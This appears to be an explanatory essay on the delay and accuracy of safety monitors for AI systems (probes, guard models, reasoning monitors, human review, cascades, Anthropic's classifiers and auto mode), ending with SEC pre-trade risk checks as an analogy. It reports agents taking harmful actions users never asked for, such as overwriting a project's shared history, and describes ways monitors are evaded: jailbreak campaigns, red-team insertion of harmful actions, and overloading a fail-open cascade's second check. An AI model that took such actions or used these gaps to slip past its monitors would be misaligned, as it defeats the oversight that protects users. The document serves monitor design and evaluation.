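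Llorente-Saguer compared a probe with three guard models on short English prompts, setting each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. WildGuard, with seven billion parameters, took 50 ms and caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, with eight billion, took 74 ms and caught 93%. ShieldGemma, with nine billion, took 90 ms and caught 30%. The probe caught 80%.

ShieldGemma looks much better on a more common measure. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher 94% of the time. But it also gives high scores to harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. Keeping false alarms at 1% therefore requires a threshold so high that most real attacks fall below it.

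Unlike a probe, a guard model works with any assistant, including one that runs on somebody else's servers. But it can only check the text it receives against the policy it learned, so it misses harms that fall outside that policy or that it lacks the knowledge to recognise. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether digoxin is fatal and the assistant replies that it isn't. Their guard classified the answer as harmless, although an overdose of this heart drug can kill.

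### Monitors that write out their reasoning

A reasoning monitor writes an analysis before it gives its verdict. This lets it compare an action with what the user asked for, or connect several steps that look innocent separately. Writing the analysis also multiplies the delay, because every word takes another pass through the model.

Liu and colleagues timed two guard models with eight billion parameters each. GuardReasoner generated about 269 tokens of reasoning per case and took 792 ms, while RealGuard, the team's own system, took 57 ms. Nearly all the difference comes from generating text. GuardReasoner produced about 270 more tokens in total and took 735 ms longer, or 2.7 ms per extra token.

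The actual waits may have been much longer. The models ran on eight cases at once, and the reported times are per case. The very low figure of 2.7 ms per token suggests that these are batch times divided by eight. If so, each case waited about 0.45 seconds for RealGuard's verdict and 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner's. The ratio between the two would be the same, but only RealGuard would then fit into a one-second budget.

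RealGuard saves time by feeding its internal state back in as the next input where GuardReasoner would write a sentence of reasoning. It does this fewer than two times per case on average, then writes its labels. Training starts from a model that already reasons in writing and replaces the written parts with these states step by step. RealGuard's average F1 over three tasks was 84.9, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner.

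A further experiment tested what written reasoning contributes by continuing GuardReasoner's training in two ways, with written reasoning and with only the final labels. At eight billion parameters, the reasoning version scored 83.6 and the labels-only version 83.0. At three billion, the labels-only version was slightly ahead. Both versions started from a model already trained on written reasoning, so the labels-only version may have kept some of that benefit. Even so, 0.6 points is a small gain for more than ten times the delay. On prompts designed to deceive, GuardReasoner did beat RealGuard at the largest size, by 93.6 to 92.6.

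These tests used single exchanges between a user and an assistant. Written reasoning may help the monitor more on an agent's long transcript, where there is more to work out.

Developers often want the explanation for their records, and in that case it can come after the verdict. ThinkGuard, another model in the comparison, gives its label after 38 ms and then spends about 1.5 seconds explaining it, so the action can go ahead or stop without waiting for the explanation. But an explanation written afterwards can't improve the verdict, and it may justify a wrong one. In the digoxin case, RealGuard's separate explanation model described the false answer as factual information.

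### Human review

A person may take a few seconds to reach a verdict if they are watching the agent, and hours if they are not. People get bored, unlike the other checks here, but they often know things that no monitor can find in the transcript, such as that a database with "test" in its name holds real customer data.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's commands. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

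The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change with session length.

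The study had too many participants for chance to explain the result, but its design limits what we can conclude. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Each saw only one dangerous command, and it was obvious, so the study doesn't measure how people handle subtle cases where their own knowledge would matter. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Finally, Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made the product the default.

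Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are surely harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

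People may do better with fewer, larger questions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Constant prompts, by contrast, lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

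### Does a slower check catch more?

The table collects the measured delays. "Caught" means the share of harmful cases that the check flagged.

| Check | Delay | Hardware | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | under 1 ms | Server processor | No separate figure | Majhi and colleagues |
| Neural probe on Llama 3.1 8B | under 1 ms | Not given | F1 of 83 and 84 on two test sets | Khatri and colleagues |
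| Linear probe sharing the model's pass | 4 ms | RTX 3070 Mobile | Caught 80% at 1% false positives | Llorente-Saguer |
| SingProbe | under 0.5% per token | Not given | F1 of 87 on answers | *SingProbe Technical Report* |
| Word-counting classifier | 3.4 ms | Server processor | Caught 96% of familiar and 27% of unfamiliar attacks | Majhi and colleagues |
| Decision trees | 49 ms | Server processor | Caught 96% and 26% | Majhi and colleagues |
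| Gemma-2B as a classifier | 48.5 ms | A100 | Caught 97% and 67% | Majhi and colleagues |
| Classifier with 322M parameters | 21.8 ms | Ascend 910C | 99% accurate on legal questions, 57% on general ones | Chen |
| WildGuard (7B) | 50 ms | RTX 3090 | Caught 99.6% at 1% false positives | Llorente-Saguer |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74 ms | RTX 3090 | Caught 93% at 1% false positives | Llorente-Saguer |
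| ShieldGemma (9B) | 90 ms | RTX 3090 | Caught 30% at 1% false positives | Llorente-Saguer |
| RealGuard (8B) | 57 ms per case, in batches of eight | Not given | F1 of 84.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner (8B), with written reasoning | 792 ms per case, in batches of eight | Not given | F1 of 84.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Auto mode's classifier | Not given | Not given | Caught 89% of dangerous commands | Anthropic |
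| Paid testers | Not given | None | Caught 13.6% of the same commands | Anthropic |

Only rows from the same source can be compared fairly, and even some of those can't. Llorente-Saguer timed the probe on a laptop chip and the guards on a faster desktop chip, but applied the probe to much smaller models. Rankings can also differ between sources. WildGuard was faster than Llama Guard 3 in Llorente-Saguer's study (50 ms against 74 ms) but slower in the tests by Liu and colleagues (74 ms against 29 ms). Hardware can matter more than the choice of model. Mamba-130M, a small neural network that Majhi and colleagues also tested, took 24 ms on an A100 and 1.7 seconds on an ordinary processor.

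The accuracy figures depend just as much on the test set. F1 changes with the share of harmful cases, even if the check behaves the same way. In the test of unfamiliar attacks, 97% of the prompts were malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 98.5. F1 scores of 84 in one row and 87 in another therefore don't show which check is better.

In several cases, a faster check caught more than a slower one tested in the same study. ShieldGemma was the slowest of the three guards and caught the least. When Majhi and colleagues disguised familiar attacks by swapping letters for digits and inserting invisible characters, the word-counting classifier still caught 91% in about 3 ms, while Gemma-2B caught 56% in about 49 ms. The likely reason is that enough telltale words survived for counting to work, while the garbled text was too unlike normal language for Gemma-2B to classify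 reliably.

Kramár and colleagues found something similar among much larger models. They had three versions of Gemini 2.5 classify the same prompts that their probes did, and scored each classifier with a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Flash had an error of 2.0%, and the larger and more expensive Pro had 2.2%. The ten-token probe had 2.6%, for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and beat Flash Lite, the smallest version, at 3.7%. The margins of error are wide, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The study reports cost but not delay.

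The larger models did better on attacks that take more understanding to recognize. When the request became malicious only over several turns of a conversation, the ten-token probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Gemma-2B's advantage over word counting on unfamiliar attacks fits the same pattern. Extra time seems to help most when an attack looks new or its meaning is spread over a long text, and very little when it resembles the training data.

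Giving a classifier better information can also help it catch more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier by inserting harmful actions into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. In a second round, with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Looking up whether a repository is public takes little time, and without that fact even a long analysis could not tell a routine upload from a leak.

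## Screening everything cheaply and escalating what looks suspicious

Fast checks handle familiar cases about as well as slow ones, so a developer can save time and money by reserving slow checks for the cases that need them. In a cascade, a fast check screens everything and escalates suspicious cases to a slower one, which may be a larger classifier, a reasoning monitor or a person.

### The arithmetic of two checks

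Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the costly one, and *q* the escalation rate, which is the share of cases the cheap check passes on. Every case pays for the cheap check, and a share *q* pays for the costly one as well:

*average cost = c₁ + q × c₂*

The cascade costs less than running the expensive check on every case if *q*, the share of cases it escalates, is below 1 − *c*₁ ÷ *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per case of the cheap and expensive checks. If the cheap check costs a third as much as the expensive one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than two thirds of cases.

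The average delay has the same form, *d*₁ + *q* × *d*₂, if the second check starts when the first one finishes. If the first check takes 20 ms (*d*₁), the second takes 2 seconds (*d*₂) and the escalation rate is 4% (*q*), the average is 20 + 0.04 × 2,000 = 100 ms.

Because harmful cases are rare, the escalation rate depends almost entirely on the first check's false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful, and the first check flags 95% of the harmful cases and 4% of the harmless ones. It escalates about 4.1% of all cases.

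The cascade can catch only the harmful cases that its first check flags. If that check flags 95% of harmful cases and the second check confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even a perfect second check could not raise this above 95%, because it never receives the other 5%. The second check also reduces false positives. If the first check flags 4% of harmless cases and the second confirms 2% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08%.

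The tail rises much more abruptly than the average. These are the delays for checks that always take 20 ms and 2 seconds:

| Escalation rate | Average | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 4% | 100 ms | 20 ms | 2.02 s |
| 6% | 140 ms | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |
| 10% | 220 ms | 2.02 s | 2.02 s |

Once more than 5% of cases escalate, the 95th-percentile delay is that of an escalated case. Raising the escalation rate from 4.9% to 5.1% adds only 4 ms to the average delay but multiplies the 95th percentile by a hundred. If the slow check's time varies and the escalation rate is *q*, the 95th percentile for all cases is the 1 − 5% ÷ *q* quantile of the escalated cases' delays. At an escalation rate of 10%, that is the median delay of an escalated case.

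At 6%, an agent's run of 200 checked actions waits 28 seconds in total, including about 12 two-second pauses.

A cheaper check can be slower. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade in which decision trees on an ordinary processor pass uncertain prompts to Mamba-130M, the small neural network, on a GPU. The trees cost less than the network ($2.77 against $6.80 per million prompts) but take about twice as long (49 ms against 24 ms). In the test of unfamiliar attacks, the trees escalated 20% of prompts and the cascade took 43 ms on average, which is slower than running the network alone.

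The cascade saved money, though probably less than the paper's cost figure of $3.58 per million suggests. That figure seems to include only the cost of the check that decided each prompt. Escalated prompts go through both checks, and counting both gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80 = $4.15 per million.

### Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used two classifiers without a cascade. They guard Claude against jailbreaks, especially requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt. The other checks the answer as Claude writes it, estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold.

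An early prototype held up well in more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. It also had a bug that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so for those tokens the inline check worked like an asynchronous one.

The improved version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

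In Constitutional Classifiers++, the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. This needed 50% more computation than the older system because a larger model had to read the answers. They then added a cascade, and finally a probe.

Red-teamers attacked every version for rewards of up to $35,000, looking for a single method that would get most of eight forbidden questions answered. Language models graded the answers against checklists drawn from an unprotected model's replies. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. Because some systems received far more attacks than others, the paper compares vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

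| System | Computation (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

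The vulnerability rates fall steadily, but the counts are very small. If the final system were no better than the older one, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in seven. For the exchange classifier, it would occur about one time in four. The campaigns also differed, because Anthropic changed half the questions for the last two systems, gave participants the old ones to practise on and raised some rewards. This probably made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and much effort.

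The evidence on compute is firmer, and the cascade formula reproduces most of it. In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The small classifier's share is 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77%, as the paper reports.

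By the same calculation, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than the large classifier alone, but the paper's figures give a saving of only 1.8 times. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient large classifier rather than from the cascade. Rounding may explain some of the gap, and escalated conversations may be longer than average.

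The small classifier used 77% of the compute, so even an escalation rate of zero would have saved only 23%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so compute fell from 0.433 to about 0.055, a factor of 7.9, in line with the eightfold cut in the paper. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the total saving is about 40-fold. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.

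The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system processes live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. If the probe's flags had blocked answers directly, the system would have refused 5.5% of traffic, 110 times as much. A shadow deployment measures escalations and refusals on real user requests, which a test set may not resemble. It provides little information about misses, because nobody knows which of the unflagged exchanges were harmful.

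Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38-point figure from January 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own implementation of the older design on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions just before it.

The paper doesn't report delays. The escalation rate is 5.5%, slightly more than 5%, so the 95th-percentile delay is that of an escalated exchange, though one of the fastest of them. Users may not notice all of this delay, since the checks run while the model is writing.

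### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage cascade to check an agent's commands. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs both stages. It first acts as a quick filter, answering yes or no in a single token under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a command, it processes the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the server can reuse nearly all the computation from the first stage, and most of the extra time goes into generating the reasoning.

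The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This gives it less to read and keeps the agent from persuading it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

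Anthropic measured the errors after each stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the slower stage increased misses. That stage examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not raise new ones. It cancelled about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the justified alarms on real actions.

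In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to a program, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Writing out its reasoning probably gives the model more opportunity to justify an action this way. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

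Because the two stages had different instructions, and so in effect different thresholds, these results don't show that reasoning makes a classifier less accurate. A quick filter permissive enough to block only 0.4% of harmless actions might have missed far more than 17% of the dangerous ones.

The sample of 52 dangerous actions is also very small, and it includes only actions that somebody noticed. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine actions, with a margin of error from about 9% to 30%. For the quick filter's 6.6%, the margin runs from about 2% to 17%. (That rate would be 3.4 actions, so it may be an average over several runs.) The thousand invented data leaks give a more precise comparison, and misses roughly tripled there too, but invented cases may be easier to recognize than real ones.

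The full cascade misses more dangerous actions than the quick filter alone, but it interrupts the agent far less often. Of 200 harmless actions that reach the classifier, the quick filter alone would block 17, while the full cascade would block 0.8 on average. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the reasoning stage would let through about 810 more harmless actions and one more dangerous one in every 10,000. That may be acceptable for an agent editing a hobby project, but not for one with access to a hospital's databases. Anthropic warns against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high.

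The classifier escalates 8.5% of the actions it checks to its reasoning stage, so its 95th percentile delay includes time spent reasoning. Anthropic published no times for either stage. Fewer than 8.5% of all tool calls wait for reasoning, because auto mode exempts many routine actions from the classifier.

### Classifiers that stop early on easy cases

A single classifier can also work as a cascade if it stops calculating once the answer is clear. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built one that starts as a linear probe. It can then add terms that multiply together pairs of numbers from the model's internal state, then groups of three, and so on up to five. After each step it converts the total into a probability of harm, and it stops if that probability is below τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, it stops immediately for a prompt at 3% or 96%, but adds the next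 terms for one at 40%. A lower τ requires more certainty before stopping, so the average prompt takes more compute.

For this to work, the classifier has to give sensible answers even when it stops early. Oldfield and colleagues therefore trained it one term at a time, keeping the earlier weights fixed while training the later ones. When they trained all the terms together, the classifier was unreliable if stopped early.

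On Google's Gemma 3 27B, stopping early was about as accurate as calculating every term and took little more computation than the linear probe. But the full classifier was only slightly better than the linear probe, with an F1 of 88.9 compared with 88.0. On three other models, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points. In some cases, adding terms made the results worse.

Stopping early also saves little time. The full classifier needs about 257 times as many multiplications as the linear probe, but that is only around a million per prompt, while the model needs billions per token. Stopping early would save much more in a monitor whose later steps are slow, such as one that writes out its reasoning. The main tests covered only harmful prompts, not harmful answers. The classifier also averages the internal states over the whole prompt, so it may share the linear probe's weakness on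 very long texts.

*D²-Monitor* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion language models, which write by revising a whole draft many times. A linear probe scores every revision, and the monitor counts how many scores fall close to the line between harmful and harmless. If there are too many, a more complex probe examines that stretch of revisions and makes the final decision.

### When the cheap check is confidently wrong

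Cascades differ in what they escalate. Anthropic's cascades escalate whatever looks harmful. OpenAI's, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, begins with a filter that only detects sensitive topics. The cascades of Majhi and colleagues and of Oldfield and colleagues escalate cases that look uncertain, so the first check can also block a case without escalating it. Under any of these rules, a harmful case gets through if the first check confidently classifies it as harmless.

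Majhi and colleagues built a cascade in which decision trees escalate a prompt to a neural network if its score is within 0.15 of the midpoint between harmless and harmful. Most of the unfamiliar attacks scored well below that range, so the trees did not escalate them. Judging by its F1 score, the cascade caught only about 40% of the unfamiliar attacks, while the neural network caught 97.5% when it checked every prompt.

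Widening the range from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the F1 score on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573. On familiar attacks, it added about a millisecond of latency and changed the F1 score by no more than 0.002, so a developer who tested only on these would conclude that the narrow range was good enough.

Majhi and colleagues also found that the word-counting classifier and the neural network made different mistakes. On familiar prompts, only 23% of their errors overlapped. The paper presents this as a reason to combine the two kinds of check, but whether it helps depends on how they are combined. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful cases:

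| How the misses overlap | Missed if both must flag | Missed if one flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same cases | 10% | 10% |
| Misses are independent | 19% | 1% |
| No case escapes both | 20% | 0% |

A cascade like auto mode's blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. The best second check therefore misses the same attacks as the first but raises different false alarms. If each check flags 4% of harmless actions, the cascade blocks only 0.16% of them when the errors are independent, but 4% when both checks flag the same ones. Developers can rarely find such a pair, so they usually set the first check to flag almost anything suspicious. It then misses very few attacks, so it hardly matters whether the second check misses the same ones.

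Anthropic's final system makes better use of the differences between its detectors' errors. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with the large classifier's, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. A high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a mildly harmless score from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested several combinations on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. The probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's than the small classifier's were, and pairing the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. However, the combination doesn't help against attacks that the probe fails to escalate.

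Error rates measured on recorded attacks can also underestimate how often a system will fail when people are actively trying to defeat it. An attacker who can try many times only has to find something the first check passes, however good the second check is.

### Choosing the thresholds

The delay limit determines what share of cases the first check may escalate. If the average delay must not exceed *B*, the escalation rate can be at most (*B* − *d*₁) ÷ *d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the delays added by the first and second checks. If 95% of cases must also meet a limit that the second check alone would exceed, the rate can be at most 5%, or 1% if 99% of cases must meet it.

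Suppose the fast check takes 10 ms and the slow one 800 ms, and the developer wants a 95th percentile latency below 100 ms and a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. If the 100 ms limit applied to average latency, the developer could escalate 11% of prompts, but the 95th percentile limit requires escalating less than 5%. To leave some margin, the developer runs the fast check on 100,000 ordinary, harmless prompts and sets the escalation threshold at the score that 4% of them exceed. The slow check then receives 4,000 harmless prompts and may block 100 of them, so the developer sets its threshold at the score that 2.5% of those prompts exceed.

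The last step is to run known attacks through both the fast first check and the slower second check. If the first flags 92% of them and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 87%. Adjusting the second check can't raise this above 92%. Escalating 10% of cases might let the first check flag 97% of attacks, but the 95th-percentile latency would then be around 810 ms. The second check would also need a higher threshold for blocking, because it would now receive 10,000 harmless prompts and could still block only 100 of them. It would probably confirm a smaller share of the flagged attacks, which would offset some of the gain. If 87% isn't enough, the developer needs a better first check or a longer latency budget.

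Cunningham and colleagues instead set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted the resulting 10% escalation rate. This makes sense when computation is the main concern and some requests can be slow. Sharma and colleagues, whose system had no cascade, tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt and answer classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within fixed false positive limits on three sets of harmless requests.

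*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes checks that run on roadside equipment and must finish within 150 ms. The full set took 118 ms at the 95th percentile. With the threshold at 0.42, the safety classifier flagged 2.7% of harmless cases, just under the limit of 3%, and missed 2.0% of harmful ones. These error rates seem to come from the same data used to set the threshold, so they may be higher in live use.

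Streamed answers need a stricter threshold because the monitor checks each one many times. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The alarm can stop the answer or escalate it, so a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless answer. If each check has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 checks has about a 2% chance of a false alarm, so the developer has to measure false alarms per answer, not per check. The paper's method sets the threshold so that the risk of error has a provable limit. Such guarantees usually assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but attackers try to make theirs different.

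Thresholds can also stop working when traffic changes. Suppose the second check is busy half the time when 5% of requests are escalated. In the simple queue model, a rise to 9% makes it busy 90% of the time, and the average wait for its verdict becomes five times as long. At 10%, the queue grows without limit. An attacker could overload the second check by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious, and then get a real attack past a fail-open cascade even though the first check had flagged it.

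## Risk checks on orders in financial markets

The cascades used to monitor AI models usually take milliseconds or seconds to return a result. Trading firms competing for the same offer have only microseconds. Until 2011, some US brokers let these firms send orders without any checks.

### Naked access

Only registered brokers and dealers can join a US stock exchange, so other trading firms send their orders through a member. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for it. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission explained its new rule for such brokers, describes two ways of sharing an identifier. With direct market access, the client's orders pass through the broker's computers on their way to the exchange, while sponsored access lets them bypass those computers.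 Traders call sponsored access "naked" or "unfiltered" if nothing checks the orders before they reach the exchange.

Fortis Clearing (2010), which gave trading firms access to exchanges around the world, told the SEC that naked access, which bypasses the broker, made execution faster and more certain. It also cut equipment costs, and clients didn't have to show a broker what they were trading.

Sponsored access of any kind could also bring volume discounts. Lime Brokerage (2010), a broker for high-speed traders, gave the SEC the example of Nasdaq, which paid brokers a rebate for offers that other traders then accepted. A broker received $0.00295 a share if it supplied more than 95 million shares a day this way, but $0.00200 if it supplied fewer than 20 million. A small firm that supplied ten million shares a day could therefore earn up to $9,500 more each day by trading under a large broker's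 name.

Nobody knew exactly how common naked access was. The research firm Aite Group put it at 38% of US stock trading, according to press reports that the SEC cited, but Fortis Clearing estimated about 10%. Lime Brokerage thought naked access probably made up a much larger share of orders than of trades, since high-speed traders often cancel more than 90% of their orders.

Some brokers took their clients' word that the clients had their own checks. A broker could then be unaware of trading for which it was legally responsible, and unable to stop it. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. That is $6 million a second, so a detection delay of two minutes would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The firm could resell the shares, but if their price had fallen by 1%, it would lose $7.2 million. A credit limit of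 $1 million, checked before each order, would stop the same algorithm after 166 orders, or about a sixth of a second.

### Which checks must come before the order

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It applies to every broker or dealer with access to an exchange, including those that trade only for themselves, and it effectively bans naked access. Some checks must come before the order, while others may follow the trade:

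| Check | When | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size limits | Before the order | The order, the current price and a fixed limit |
| Duplicate orders | Before the order | The client's recent orders |
| Credit limit for each client, capital limit for the broker's own trading | Before the order | The running total of orders |
| Trading halts, restricted securities and exchange rules for special types of order | Before the order | A list of current restrictions |
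| Reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Immediately after the trade | The trade and the client behind it |
| Surveillance for fraud and manipulation | Later, "in a timely fashion" | Patterns over many orders, and often the trader's intent |
| Review of the controls themselves | At least once a year | How well the controls have worked |

The credit limit caused the most argument. Goldman Sachs suggested that brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once these exceeded the limit. The SEC refused, because a client can run up a large exposure before the broker learns which orders have led to trades. Suppose a client with a $1 million limit sends 500 orders of $10,000 each before the broker receives the first trade report. A check that counts orders would stop the client after the first 100, but one that counts only completed trades would still show a total of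 zero and let through all $5 million.

But counting every order in full would often block traders who cancel most of theirs. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders by how likely they are to lead to a trade. If one in ten of a client's orders usually leads to a trade, a hundred open orders of $10,000 each might count as $100,000 instead of $1 million. This leaves the broker exposed if the client's habits change or a sudden price move completes all the orders at once, so the broker has to keep checking its estimate against how many orders actually trade.

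A credit limit also has to cover several exchanges. The SEC allows a broker to split it, for example by giving a client with a $1 million limit $200,000 at each of five exchanges. Each check then needs only the client's total at that exchange, with no message to the other four. However, the client can't place a $300,000 order at any one of them, even after trading nothing elsewhere, because the broker may not move unused allowance between exchanges. A developer who runs copies of an agent in several data centers could divide a spending limit in the same way, with the same drawback.

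The rule also requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive" control of the checks, so only the broker can raise a client's limit during the day. The broker may buy the software from another company, but not from the client or anyone affiliated with the client, because the SEC did not want clients to police themselves. It must test the software rather than rely on the seller's assurances, even if the seller is an exchange. Clients may add stricter checks of their own.

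The one exception is when the client is itself a registered broker and knows more about the person behind the order. The two firms can then agree in writing that the client will perform certain regulatory checks, such as looking for manipulation in accounts that the first broker can see only as a combined total. The first broker remains responsible, and it can't hand over the credit limit or the checks for mistaken orders.

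Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its review. The broker Lek Securities objected that a chief executive is unlikely to be an expert on such systems. The SEC replied that specialists would do most of the work and that the chief executive would spend about five hours on it. Nobody can inspect a complex trading system thoroughly in that time, so the main effect is probably to make a senior person answerable. Knight Capital was subject to this requirement in 2012. The rule still applies, and in its 2025 *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* the SEC sought to renew approval for the rule's paperwork.

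### What firms said about delay

When the SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, it expected the checks to add 200 to 500 microseconds to orders that had previously reached exchanges without a broker's checks. A blink takes at least 100,000 microseconds. Several firms nevertheless objected to the delay. A committee of the American Bar Association (2010) warned that the delay would make some small firms' algorithms ineffective and put those firms out of business. Fortis Clearing predicted an "arms race" between brokers to offer the fastest checks. It also expected some clients to join exchanges themselves to build the checks into their own systems, and feared that these clients' controls would be weaker than their former brokers'.

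Lime Brokerage supported pre-trade checks but objected to repeating them. If a small broker traded through a larger one, both might check the same order, and the small broker's clients would bear the extra delay. The SEC answered that the rule requires only one layer of checks, by the broker with access to the exchange. But a small broker that had already checked its orders would still have to send them through the larger broker's financial checks or join the exchange itself.

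The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders down, might reduce trading and could drive some small firms out of business, but it judged that preventing a disorderly market mattered more. It also pointed out that the rule would bind every broker. Delay hurts a high-speed trader mainly by putting its order behind a rival's, so a delay that all of them share does much less damage. Wedbush Securities, another broker, had made a similar argument for applying some checks to all orders. The SEC feared that without a rule, competition could push even brokers that had refused to offer naked access into offering it.

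Firms selling these checks soon reported much lower latencies than the SEC had expected. On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime Brokerage announced that its full set of checks added less than 10 microseconds. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed two or three microseconds. Lime's *Trade Execution*, a later product page, advertises "single-digit microseconds".

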